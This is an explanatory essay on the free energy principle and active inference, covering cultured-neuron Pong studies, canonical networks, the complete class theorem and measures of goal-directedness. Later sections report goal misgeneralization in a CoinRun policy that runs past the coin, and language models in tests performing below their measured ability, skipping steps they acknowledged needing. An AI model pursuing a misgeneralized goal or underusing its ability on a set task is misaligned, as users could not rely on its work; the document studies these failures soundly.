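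The success or failure of a particular model does not count for or against the free energy principle. The study of rat neurons supports a particular rule for how synapses change. The Pong study gives weaker support to a claim about what cultured neurons avoid. Neither study validates the principle, and it was a mistake to expect that either would.

Mechanics also leaves the modeller less freedom than active inference does. A physicist can measure a pendulum's length without watching it swing, and the same law of gravity applies to the moon. Active inference modellers often infer an agent's preferences from the behaviour they want to explain. When they do, critics can fairly call the explanation unfalsifiable, and replying that the underlying mathematics is a theorem does not answer the complaint.

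A principle that nobody can test may still be useful if it keeps leading people to good models. Some advocates of the free energy principle have become more modest about how often it has done so. In the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), Ramstead writes that the principle has in some respects yet to live up to the hype, reports the detractors' view that the literature offers "post hoc explanations of data", and asks whether the principle is "too true to be good".

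### Reactive, sentient and intentional

Kagan and colleagues wrote in the title of the Pong study that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which they define as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Ashby's homeostat would probably be sentient by that definition, since it responded to disturbances by rearranging itself. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter from thirty researchers, questioned whether the cultures had displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour, and defended scientists' negative reaction as legitimate. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the word in a deflationary, technical sense, as with "surprise" and "belief", and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

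Most readers take "sentient" to mean able to feel, even when a paper defines it differently, so a glossary would only partly help. The technical meaning also changed. Friston and colleagues reserve "sentient" for behaviour based on a model of the consequences of actions, which requires more than adaptive responsiveness. Reactive behaviour lacks such a model, while intentional behaviour adds a goal from which the agent plans backwards. They illustrate the differences with simulations.

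The first was a game of Pong on a grid 5 squares wide and 6 high. The simulated agent started with no information about how its hidden states related to its input, and a miss filled that input with noise. It kept missing for about the first 150 steps. By then it had learned that some states lead to unpredictable input. This ambiguity gives those states a high expected free energy, so the agent began to avoid them, and its rallies reached up to seven hits. On a grid 8 squares wide and 4 high, where the agent had to move the paddle earlier, its rallies never exceeded four hits.

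Friston and colleagues then set the hidden states in which the paddle meets the ball as the agent's goal. Within three minutes of simulated time, it played the harder game fluently. The agent plans backward from the goal. It marks every state from which one move reaches the goal, then every state from which one move reaches a marked state, and continues until it has marked its present state. If that takes 12 rounds, the goal is 12 moves away, and the agent heavily penalizes any next move that would leave it more than 11 moves away.

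In the second simulation, an agent first explored a maze of 100 squares, visiting every square before it returned to any. With a mild preference against black squares (odds of about 3 to 1 against), it crossed one on the way to its target, but with a strong preference (about 55 to 1), it took a route of about 20 steps that avoided them all.

The third used a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with four coloured balls on three pillars and 360 possible arrangements. Two agents tried the same 100 problems, and both evaluated only their next move. One agent preferred observations resembling the solution, and it failed whenever a problem needed five moves or more. The other also worked backwards from the solution, and it solved all 100.

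These results show that planning backwards is powerful. Computer scientists have known this since the 1950s as dynamic programming, and Friston and colleagues acknowledge that they draw on it. Once the agent knows which arrangements lead to which, an ordinary search program could solve the puzzle without calculating any free energy. As in the T-maze, a comparison with an agent that looks only one move ahead mostly shows how much worse an agent does when it plans no further than that.

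The boundary between the lower two grades is less clear than the "bright line" that Friston and colleagues describe. They put model-free reinforcement learning on the reactive side, with thermostats. Such a method learns from rewards which action works best in each situation, and can store the results in a table without predicting what any action will lead to. Whether that description fits a large trained network depends on what the network has learned to compute. But they also put KL control on the reactive side, even though it predicts the results of its actions and chooses the one whose anticipated states are closest to the preferred ones. KL control has no uncertainty about the current state, so the line they draw in practice seems to depend on uncertainty as well as prediction.

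They also claim that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour. Yet they mention model-based reinforcement learning, which simulates possible futures before selecting actions and so should count as sentient by their own definition. The absence of an explicit reward doesn't settle how the cultures learned either. Cognitive Wonderland observes that the random pulses can be regarded as a punishment, and a reinforcement learner penalized for each miss would also learn to hit. Telling the simulated agent to aim for hits is similarly close to rewarding it for them, although Friston and colleagues reject the comparison.

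The top grade also has an odd consequence. Friston and colleagues say that a baby could not, by definition, act intentionally, because it lacks a precise model of hidden states and any way to specify an intended state. One might reasonably doubt the definition, since a baby reaching for a spoon seems to act intentionally.

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, draw a similar boundary in less provocative terms. For them, cognition begins when an organism can disengage from the present and consider situations other than the actual one. They don't count flexible behaviour alone as cognition, because bacteria would then qualify. They also warn that a system may fit a free energy description without carrying out the computation it describes.

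That warning applies to the cultures. Friston and colleagues argue that the neurons may be sentient but not intentional, because they produced short rallies like the first simulated agent but never played fluently like the second. But a poor player may still have a goal, and a simple link from the ball's position to the paddle's movement could also produce short rallies. The preprint's abstract said that such networks learn "in the absence of reward or reinforcement". In the published version, *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues say only that the cultures changed their activity in ways that improved their play.

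An experiment could show whether a culture belongs in the middle grade. Researchers would first let it learn to hit the ball. Then, in the same session, they would switch the game off and repeatedly deliver the burst that normally marks a hit, followed each time by random pulses. If the culture predicts the results of its actions, it should start avoiding the ball as soon as play resumes. If it has only learned to respond to the ball by moving the paddle, it should keep hitting the ball until new feedback changes that response.

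## A neural network that learns a maze: the equivalence with active inference

The equations that Isomura's group fitted to cultured rat neurons came from an earlier result about networks that also act. Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, proved that networks of a certain kind carry out the same calculation as an active inference agent, and they simulated one such network learning its way through a maze. *Neurons are potential statisticians*, a summary for general readers, presents the proof as support for the free energy principle as a "universal characterisation of neural networks", although the proof covers fewer networks than that phrase suggests.

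### The network and its Bayesian counterpart

A canonical network has two layers of neurons, and a number between 0 and 1 represents how strongly each neuron fires. The middle layer receives the sensory input together with its own activity from a moment earlier. The output layer receives the middle layer's activity and determines what the network does. Once the activity has settled,

x(t) = sig(W o(t) + K x(t − Δt) + h)
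y(t) = sig(V x(t − Δt) + m).

Here o is the input, x and y are the activities of the middle and output layers, and W, K and V are connection strengths. The firing thresholds, h and m, are defined so that a higher value makes firing easier. The sigmoid function, sig, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each output neuron's activity is the probability that the network makes the corresponding decision.

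Isomura and colleagues also assume that activity and connection strengths both change in the direction that reduces a single cost function, and that a chemical signal such as dopamine adjusts learning after a delay, when the consequences of a decision have become apparent. If Γ is the strength of that signal, from 0 to 1, the output connections change according to

change in V ∝ (1 − 2Γ) × (average product of the two neurons' activities) + stabilizing term.

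When Γ is below 0.5, this is ordinary Hebbian learning. When Γ is above 0.5, connections between neurons that fired together grow weaker instead.

The Bayesian counterpart is a decision model in which hidden states produce observations and the agent's decisions influence the next state. Isomura and colleagues integrated the activity equations to find the network's cost function and wrote out the variational free energy of the decision model. They showed that the two expressions agree term by term, except for a remainder that becomes negligible after long training.

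| Part of the network | Part of the decision model |
|---|---|
| Middle-layer activity, x | Beliefs about hidden states |
| Output-layer activity, y | Beliefs about which decision to take |
| Input connections, W | Learned link between states and observations |
| Recurrent connections, K | Learned link between one state and the next |
| Output connections, V | Learned link between states and decisions |
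| Offsets in the thresholds | Priors for states and decisions |
| Delayed signal, Γ | Risk |

The offset is the part of a threshold that does not depend on the connection strengths. Raising the prior for a decision from 0.0039 to 0.0055, as in one of the simulations, adds about 0.35 to the input of that decision's neuron at every step, regardless of the sensory data.

The row for risk reflects a decision model that treats past decisions as though the present risk had caused them, which Isomura and colleagues acknowledge is a fiction. If things have turned out badly, the agent infers that it was choosing by the opposite of a good rule and weakens the links it used. It therefore never has to calculate the future risk of each option before choosing.

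RIKEN's *The free energy principle explains neural network behavior* quotes Isomura as saying that such networks perform planning. They learn to choose actions whose benefits come later, but they don't generate plans and lack the model needed to compare them. To make the network exactly equivalent to active inference, Isomura and colleagues average the predicted state changes over all possible decisions, so the recurrent connections encode what usually happens next, not how going left would differ from going right. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues draw a "bright line" between systems that model the consequences of their actions and systems that only react. This network seems to belong on the reactive side, with the thermostat.

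### Learning the maze

The simulated agent started at the left of a maze and had 20,000 steps to reach the right edge. Its input showed which cells were open in the 11-by-11 block around it. It chose four moves at a time, from 256 possible sequences. Before training, it moved at random and ran out of time.

After each attempt, a learning phase evaluated the agent's decisions by what happened over a set period after each one. Γ was 0 if the agent moved far enough to the right, 0.45 if it moved right by less than that, and 0.55 otherwise. The factor 1 − 2Γ was 1, 0.1 or −0.1, so a long advance changed the connections ten times as much as a short one. Isomura and colleagues measured how often the agent failed and how long it took to reach the edge. Over 100 sessions, it learned to get there efficiently. It failed considerably more often when they removed the delay from the learning signal.

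They then changed the thresholds to vary the priors for decisions in 20 randomly generated mazes. The 64 options that began with a move to the right had a combined prior of about 15, 25 or 35 per cent. The agent with the strongest rightward prior did better early in training, but later it kept favouring rightward moves even as it approached a wall. Behaviour changed as the Bayesian description predicts, which supports the match between thresholds and priors.

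These priors are closer to habits than to goals. The goal comes from the risk signal Γ, and Isomura and colleagues say that the agent's prior preference is implicit in it. They chose the rule for calculating Γ. If they had assigned low risk to leftward movement instead, the same network would have learned to go left, and the proof would still apply. As they point out, their learning scheme differs from standard reinforcement learning methods that estimate the value of each action in each state, but 1 − 2Γ still acts as a reward.

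The maze was also an easy test of perception, because the "hidden" states were the observed cells themselves and the input connections started out almost correct. The agent mainly had to learn which decision to take in which surroundings.

### Does the proof reach networks trained by backpropagation?

Most networks that now play games or control robots learn by backpropagation. A program measures how good the network's output was, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each connection would have affected the result. The review *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* (2026) describes backpropagation as global and contrasts it with methods that learn from local variables, as Hebbian rules do.

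The 2022 proof does not cover typical policies trained by backpropagation. In a canonical network, activity and learning reduce the same cost function. In a typical backpropagation-trained policy, learning reduces a loss based on reward, but the activity is computed from the input and does not reduce that loss while the policy runs. These policies also tend to have many layers and often use activation functions other than the sigmoid. For other functions, Isomura and colleagues rely on a theorem that some matching Bayesian model exists, but they do not derive its form in general.

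Isomura and colleagues describe how to construct a shared cost function for a broad class of networks, using the activity rule for the latest moment and the learning rule for all earlier ones. They concede that, given long enough training, the existence of such a cost is "a mathematical truism", but add that inference and learning will be biased unless the two rules match. Assuming a shared cost therefore excludes very little by itself. The result depends mainly on the particular form of the cost, which a network trained by backpropagation need not have, so constructing a shared cost for such a network is not enough to rescue the proof.

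A network trained by backpropagation can minimize free energy if an engineer chooses free energy as the loss. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) explains that machine learning researchers use the same quantity with its sign reversed, called the "evidence lower bound", to train variational autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data. The claim that a variational autoencoder minimizes free energy therefore describes how its designers trained it. For a policy trained on reward, the claim is weaker. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) argues that one could in principle rewrite any reinforcement learning algorithm in active inference terms, provided it meets the theory's descriptive assumptions. Being able to rewrite the algorithm doesn't show that the trained network contains the priors and beliefs of the rewritten version.

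Isomura (2023), in *Bayesian mechanics of self-organising systems*, extends the result to continuous, noisy systems whose states and parameters reduce a common energy. Examples include metronomes, neurons and quantum computers. The paper treats a metronome that adjusts its frequency to match its neighbour's as learning a generative model. Isomura (2024), in *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence*, shows that canonical networks can implement Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. These networks still have two layers and use Hebbian learning.

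The 2024 extension also addresses the origin of goals. Isomura observes that the current theory assumes preferences in advance, and proposes that natural selection supplies them. In a simulation, each generation had 100 agents with eight-bit genes, and those that added binary numbers more accurately had more offspring. One of the 256 possible genes eventually took over. Selection found suitable priors, but Isomura had defined fitness as adding correctly, much as the maze experimenters had decided that moving right was good.

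### The complete class theorem

These results rest on the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald began to develop in the 1940s. One decision rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any possible state of the world and is lower in at least one. In the simplest version of the theorem, which Duanmu and Roy (2016) state in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, there are finitely many states and all losses are finite. Every undominated rule is then Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the lowest average loss for some prior over the states.

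Suppose a forager finds mushrooms that are either edible or poisonous. Picking a poisonous one carries a loss of 10, and leaving an edible one carries a loss of 1. Edible mushrooms smell good 80 per cent of the time and poisonous ones 20 per cent.

| Rule | Expected loss if edible | Expected loss if poisonous | Prior for "poisonous" that makes it optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick every mushroom | 0 | 10 | Below 2.4% |
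| Pick it if it smells good | 0.2 | 2 | 2.4% to 28.6% |
| Pick none | 1 | 0 | Above 28.6% |
| Pick it if it smells bad | 0.8 | 8 | None |

Picking bad-smelling mushrooms is worse than picking good-smelling ones in both states, so it isn't optimal under any prior. Each of the other rules is optimal for some range of priors. The theorem concerns only what a rule achieves, so a forager with an inborn reflex to grab whatever smells good fits the second row just as well as one who has calculated the odds.

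The forager's choices also aren't enough to separate beliefs from losses. A forager who thinks a fifth of mushrooms are poisonous and assigns a loss of 10 to picking one will rank every rule the same way as a forager who thinks a third are poisonous and assigns a loss of 5, because the ranking depends only on the odds of poison multiplied by the loss. Taylor's distinction between belief and desire would still be real in the foragers' heads, but nobody could recover it from these choices alone.

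The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Suppose someone estimates a length by reporting a single noisy measurement. If the noise is bell-shaped and the loss is squared error, no other rule dominates this one, but it is optimal only for a "prior" spread evenly over the whole number line, which is not a probability distribution. Duanmu and Roy explain that the link between undominated and Bayes-optimal rules does not hold in general when the unknown quantity can vary continuously. They restore a version of it by allowing infinitesimal numbers, and *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) takes a similar approach.

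Isomura and colleagues rely on this theorem, both here and in their study of rat neurons, to interpret any cost-minimizing network as Bayesian. That conclusion does not quite follow, because learning can get stuck on a rule that another rule dominates. This does not affect their result for canonical networks, because they derived it directly.

### A preference for every policy

The theorem can exclude the forager's last rule only because the losses were fixed in advance. Picking the mushrooms that smell bad would be sensible for a toxicologist who collects poisonous ones. If a modeller can choose the loss as well as the prior, the theorem cannot exclude any rule.

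Active inference makes this especially easy, because the risk term of expected free energy is zero whenever the predicted distribution of outcomes matches the preferred one. Suppose a session in the maze has two outcomes, reaching the right edge or failing, and three networks succeed 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time. One modeller decides beforehand that a maze-solver's preferred distribution should give success a probability of 0.95. Another watches each network and sets its preferred distribution to match the outcomes observed.

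| Successes | Risk, preference fixed at 0.95 / 0.05 | Risk, preference copied from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.38 | 0 |

With the fixed preference, the worst network's outcomes diverge from the preferred ones by 2.38 nats. When each network's preferences are copied from its own outcomes, the divergence is zero for all three, and even the network that nearly always fails counts as a perfect agent that strongly prefers failure. The ambiguity term is also zero because the outcome can be observed without error. Expected free energy can't go below zero here, so each network minimizes it, however it works inside.

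Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point about utility in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. For any policy, one can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the action the policy would take in each situation and 0 to any other action. The policy maximizes this function perfectly. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* accepts that this works even for a creature that only twitches, but argues that coherence arguments still imply a force pushing systems towards having goals. That may be true, but it is a claim about how systems change and doesn't refute Shah's construction.

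McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turned the idea into a theorem. They describe a goal and a set of beliefs together as an imagined environment with a success signal, and show that every system acts optimally in some such environment, although for some systems the description is trivial. If a system's behaviour is deterministic, there is even an environment where only that behaviour is optimal, because any departure from it makes success impossible. A random policy can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture were optimal, each of them would do equally well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) contains the formal treatment.

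The free energy version does not have even that limit, because matching a distribution can single out random behaviour, which maximizing the chance of success cannot do. If the preferred distribution covers whole histories of observations and actions, and a modeller copies it from a policy that chooses actions at random, then only policies that choose actions with the same probabilities in the same situations have zero risk.

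Accurate beliefs don't prevent the trivial fit. In the maze example, each network's forecast of its own success rate was exactly right, but its preferences could be chosen freely. This matters because a defender of the free energy principle could object that McGregor and colleagues allow a system to have wildly false beliefs about its surroundings. They acknowledge that work on the principle usually looks instead for one privileged set of beliefs tied to the system's actual environment.

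### Measured priors and fitted priors

The same mathematics can still support a real prediction if the modeller does not take the priors from the behaviour to be explained. Isomura and colleagues recorded the activity of their simulated networks in ten mazes and estimated the decision priors from it. They then rebuilt the networks with these priors and predicted how often the originals would fail in each session in ten unfamiliar mazes. The predictions followed the actual learning curves for all three settings of the prior.

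This success has limits. The data came from networks of exactly the assumed type, and Isomura and colleagues took the form of the risk signal as known, so they inferred the networks' habits but not the goal, which they were given. Their estimate of a prior is just an output neuron's average activity. That activity is the probability of taking a decision, so the "prior" for moving right was in effect a record of how readily the network had moved right. The estimate could still have failed to predict learning in new mazes. The group's later forecasts for cultured neurons were a harder test, because nobody had built those cells to follow the equations.

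An experimenter could do better by measuring the thresholds independently. They could stimulate single output neurons, find how much input each needs to fire, subtract the part due to its connections and calculate the prior from what remains. If that number predicted how the network chose, the prior would be a fact about the network. The governor derivation had no such independent measurement, since its authors chose the precision to reproduce an equation they already had. No one has proven a mapping from the parts of a policy trained by backpropagation to priors either. To describe such a policy in a non-trivial way, a modeller would need another constraint, such as a measure that penalizes goals that merely copy the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework provides no way to judge which attributions are better.

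The network that favoured the right had a high prior for moving that way. We could read this prior from its thresholds and use it to predict that the network will waste time against walls in a maze that hasn't been built yet. If we instead inferred a preference for being near walls after watching the network waste time there, we would only be redescribing its behaviour.

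## A trained game-playing policy: classification or relabelling?

Networks trained by backpropagation can also acquire a habit of moving right. In the video game CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and earns a reward only if it touches a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. After the policy had learned to get there reliably, they moved the coin to random places. The policy still cleared the obstacles, but it usually ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

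Active inference can readily describe this policy as preferring to observe the right-hand end and acting to bring that observation about. But someone who had watched only the training levels could have said just as confidently that it prefers the coin.

### Four descriptions of one run

In the training levels, the figure touches the coin when, and only when, it reaches the end. Suppose it does both in 95 per cent of levels. A modeller can give it a preferred distribution that assigns probability 0.95 to touching the coin, or one that assigns 0.95 to reaching the end. The risk term of expected free energy is zero either way. More training levels would not distinguish the two distributions, because touching the coin and reaching the end always happen together in those levels.

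The policy might also have no preference at all. It could be a set of rules for particular situations ("jump at a gap", "wait for the enemy to pass", "otherwise run right"), with no internal search. Or it could contain a planner that simulates routes and picks the one that ends furthest to the right. The free energy account fits both if it is read as an as-if description. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, call words such as "beliefs" and "goals" "interpretive glosses" on a network's mathematical operations. That seems right for the training levels, because a modeller can swap one gloss for another without changing any prediction.

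New levels can separate some of the descriptions:

| Description of the policy | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | End wall that lets the figure through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the coin | Runs right | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Prefers the end wall | Runs right | Runs right | Stops at the wall |
| Plans routes that lead further right | Runs right | Runs right | Runs through |
| Follows rules such as "otherwise run right" | Runs right | Runs right | Runs through |

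Langosco and colleagues built levels with such a wall. The figure reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept running. That rules out a preference for the wall, but it doesn't help decide between the planner and the bundle of heuristics. A level where the figure has to walk a long way left before it can go right would be harder for simple rules than for a planner, though training might have added a rule for that too.

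The same experiment shows that looking for preferences inside a network can mislead. During training, a component called the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the policy learns from these estimates. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the figure passed through. Of the network's components, the critic looks most like a store of preferences, but a modeller who treated its estimates as the policy's preferences would have predicted that the figure would stop at the wall.

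How often an agent gets the coin is also a poor test of whether it is pursuing the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent's small advantage may come only from having learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison between their trained policies and one that treats the coin as invisible. The trained policies missed the coin somewhat less often, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that they ignore it.

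In more varied training levels, the coin is not always at the end. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved behaviour in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that a policy trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere. These results are useful to engineers, but predicting them did not require the free energy principle.

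### What would make the label informative

Preferences copied from behaviour fit any policy, so the modeller has to restrict which preferences are allowed. One option is to allow preferences about states of the world, such as where the figure is, but not about the policy's own actions. This rules out "prefers to press right" as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out every trivial description. In an open corridor, "prefers to be further right" is nearly a restatement of "presses right". And if preferences can depend on time, the modeller can assign high value to wherever the figure was at each moment, which makes any run that never varies look perfect.

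The modeller therefore also has to state the preferences before seeing the levels that will test them, so that a reasonable guess can turn out to be wrong, as the guess about the end wall did.

A successful prediction counts for more if a description without goals would have failed. Langosco and colleagues compared descriptions with and without goals in a small grid world with four possible moves. Their "agent" hypothesis assumes that the policy is heading for one of the accessible squares. Their "device" hypothesis assumes only that the policy assigns a move to each situation. They calculated how surprising the observed paths would be under each hypothesis.

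| Policy | Surprise if an agent (nats) | Surprise if a device (nats) | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal's old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | Over 99.9% |
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | Over 99.9% |
| Gets stuck when its own starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 7% |

For the policy that heads to the old position, a gap of 15.9 nats means the agent hypothesis makes its paths about eight million times more probable than the device hypothesis does. The method can also classify a policy as a device, as it does for the one that memorized one route. But the device hypothesis is a weak alternative, because an arbitrary device needs a separately specified move for every situation. The most serious alternative explanation of the CoinRun policy is a short rule, "otherwise run right", which needs very little specification. A fair comparison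 would include such rules. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments and that choosing the prior over goals is difficult.

Comparing behaviour cannot distinguish a planner from a good set of rules when both make the same moves. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change something inside the network, such as a stored belief about where the coin is, and see whether the behaviour changes as the description predicts. The same experiment distinguished a programmed governor from Watt's.

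### Scoring a goal in nats

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the comparison with a non-agent into a single number, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a policy's actions by assuming that the policy imperfectly pursues a given goal than by treating every action as equally likely.

To calculate it, they first need a model of imperfect pursuit. For a utility function U, they use the noisy policy

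π_β(a) = exp(β × expected utility of a) / Z,

where Z is the total over the available actions. This is the exponential formula that turns utilities into preferred observations, applied to actions. When β is zero, the policy chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The principle of maximum entropy recommends this form because, among all policies that achieve a given average utility, it is the most random and so assumes the least about anything else.

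For a single choice among n actions, the score is then

goal-directedness = ln n + average of ln π_β(a),

with β set to whatever value predicts the observed actions best. The average of −ln π_β(a) is the surprise of those actions, so the score is the amount by which the goal hypothesis reduces surprise.

In their example, a mouse at the centre of a corridor smells cheese on its left or right and chooses which way to go. Utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the best β is 1.10, which makes the noisy policy do the same. The average surprise of its moves is then

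−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325,

compared with ln 2, or 0.693, for a uniform guess. The score is the difference, 0.37 nats. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, one that always does scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because β halves to compensate. They also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome its actions cannot affect, so a stone scores zero for sunshine, however reliably the sun rises. This second result restricts which systems the label fits, and the free energy principle has no equivalent restriction.

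Suppose a simplified CoinRun policy faces one junction per level and goes right 90 per cent of the time, wherever the coin is:

| Levels | Score for "wants the coin" | Score for "wants the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|
| Coin always on the right (training) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Coin on either side equally often | 0 | 0.37 |
| Coin always on the left | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The first row shows the tie between the two preferences. In the second, the policy goes towards the coin only half the time, so the coin doesn't help predict its moves. The third follows from the definition, though it looks wrong, because a policy that reliably avoids something is as predictable as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give avoidance a negative sign. They also warn that changing the levels can change the score, and suggest that a true goal might be one that keeps predicting behaviour across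 such changes.

The measure can also handle unknown goals, by searching for the utility function that best predicts the agent's actions. In one experiment, a simulated agent crossed a windy grid beside a cliff. As the experimenters enlarged the target from one square to four, an optimal agent's score for the official goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, and a goal of reaching only those squares described its behaviour better.

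That search makes trivial fits possible again. MacDermott and colleagues concede that, if the modeller allows enough utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goals defined over its own actions, so they recommend leaving actions out of the goal. They also note that the score depends only on behaviour, so a planner and a set of heuristics that each go right 90 per cent of the time get the same score, 0.37.

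### Goal-directedness tests on language models

A low score can mean that a system is incapable, not that it has no goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has an error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. They estimated the model's ability by having it only measure blocks, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured as well during the full task. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres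 on average. If the simulated towers average 17.3 centimetres and the model's actual towers average 16.6, the model scores 0.70, which is its actual gain over random choice (1.6 centimetres) divided by the simulated gain (2.3 centimetres).

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, or build the towers despite random errors and distracting passages from Wikipedia. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped,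 but the model still performed well below its measured ability.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, and also when the experimenters made a tower collapse to see whether the model would rebuild it. This consistency is the most interesting result because it suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only about one puzzle. Stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the individual scores are now mainly of historical interest.

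A modeller could redescribe the skipped measurements as success at another goal, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues admit that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. But the redescription is not automatic, because the experimenters fixed the goal in the prompt and the standard of ability in a separate test. The score therefore applies only to the prompted goal, and a model that single-mindedly pursued some other goal could score close to zero.

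A model can also make errors because it has false beliefs, and a purely behavioural test would count those errors against it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with downloadable weights, to navigate to a goal, one move at a time, on grids drawn in text that ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. They also trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the model's internal activity, to identify what the model represented in each square. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It tended to blur the positions of the model and the goal across neighbouring squares and often missed walls.

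Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded one. They infer that many failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

A realist about generative models should want this kind of evidence, but it needs two qualifications. First, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, at about 87 per cent, perhaps because the probe was limited to a single square for the goal. Second, the 57.9 per cent figure needs a baseline. There are only four moves, and in open parts of a grid two of them are often equally good, so even a random mistake would sometimes be optimal on a slightly wrong map.

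The interventions were less successful. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity at every layer at once. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions they had probed, had no effect. The probe can decode a map from the activity there, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses that map to navigate.

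Arghal and colleagues also tested whether a useless key would distract the model. In some grids, a door blocked the way and the model needed a key, which it fetched every time. When they removed the door, the model still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards it. A modeller might explain this by adding a mild preference for keys. That would only relabel the behaviour if it predicted nothing else, but it also predicts that the model will take a route with a useless key more often than an equally short one without a key. When Arghal and colleagues built grids with this choice, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

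### Plans inside a network trained without a planner

The strongest evidence about what happens inside a game-playing policy comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a figure pushes boxes onto targets. The figure cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it the rules or a procedure for planning. The network has three layers that pass information to one another and run three times before each move. It played well and, as a planner would, solved more levels when given extra time before moving, but heuristics might have produced the same behaviour.

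Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning network to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained simple probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square of the board, which way a box would next leave that square. The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the figure still for five steps, the routes became more accurate. In some levels, the network appeared to form an obvious route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one.

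To check whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the internal activity so that it represented the short route as squares the figure would never enter, and added a push towards the long route at its start. The figure then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they altered. The same method sent a box along the long route in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. Random changes of similar size worked much less often. Researchers can therefore change the network's behaviour by overwriting a stored plan.

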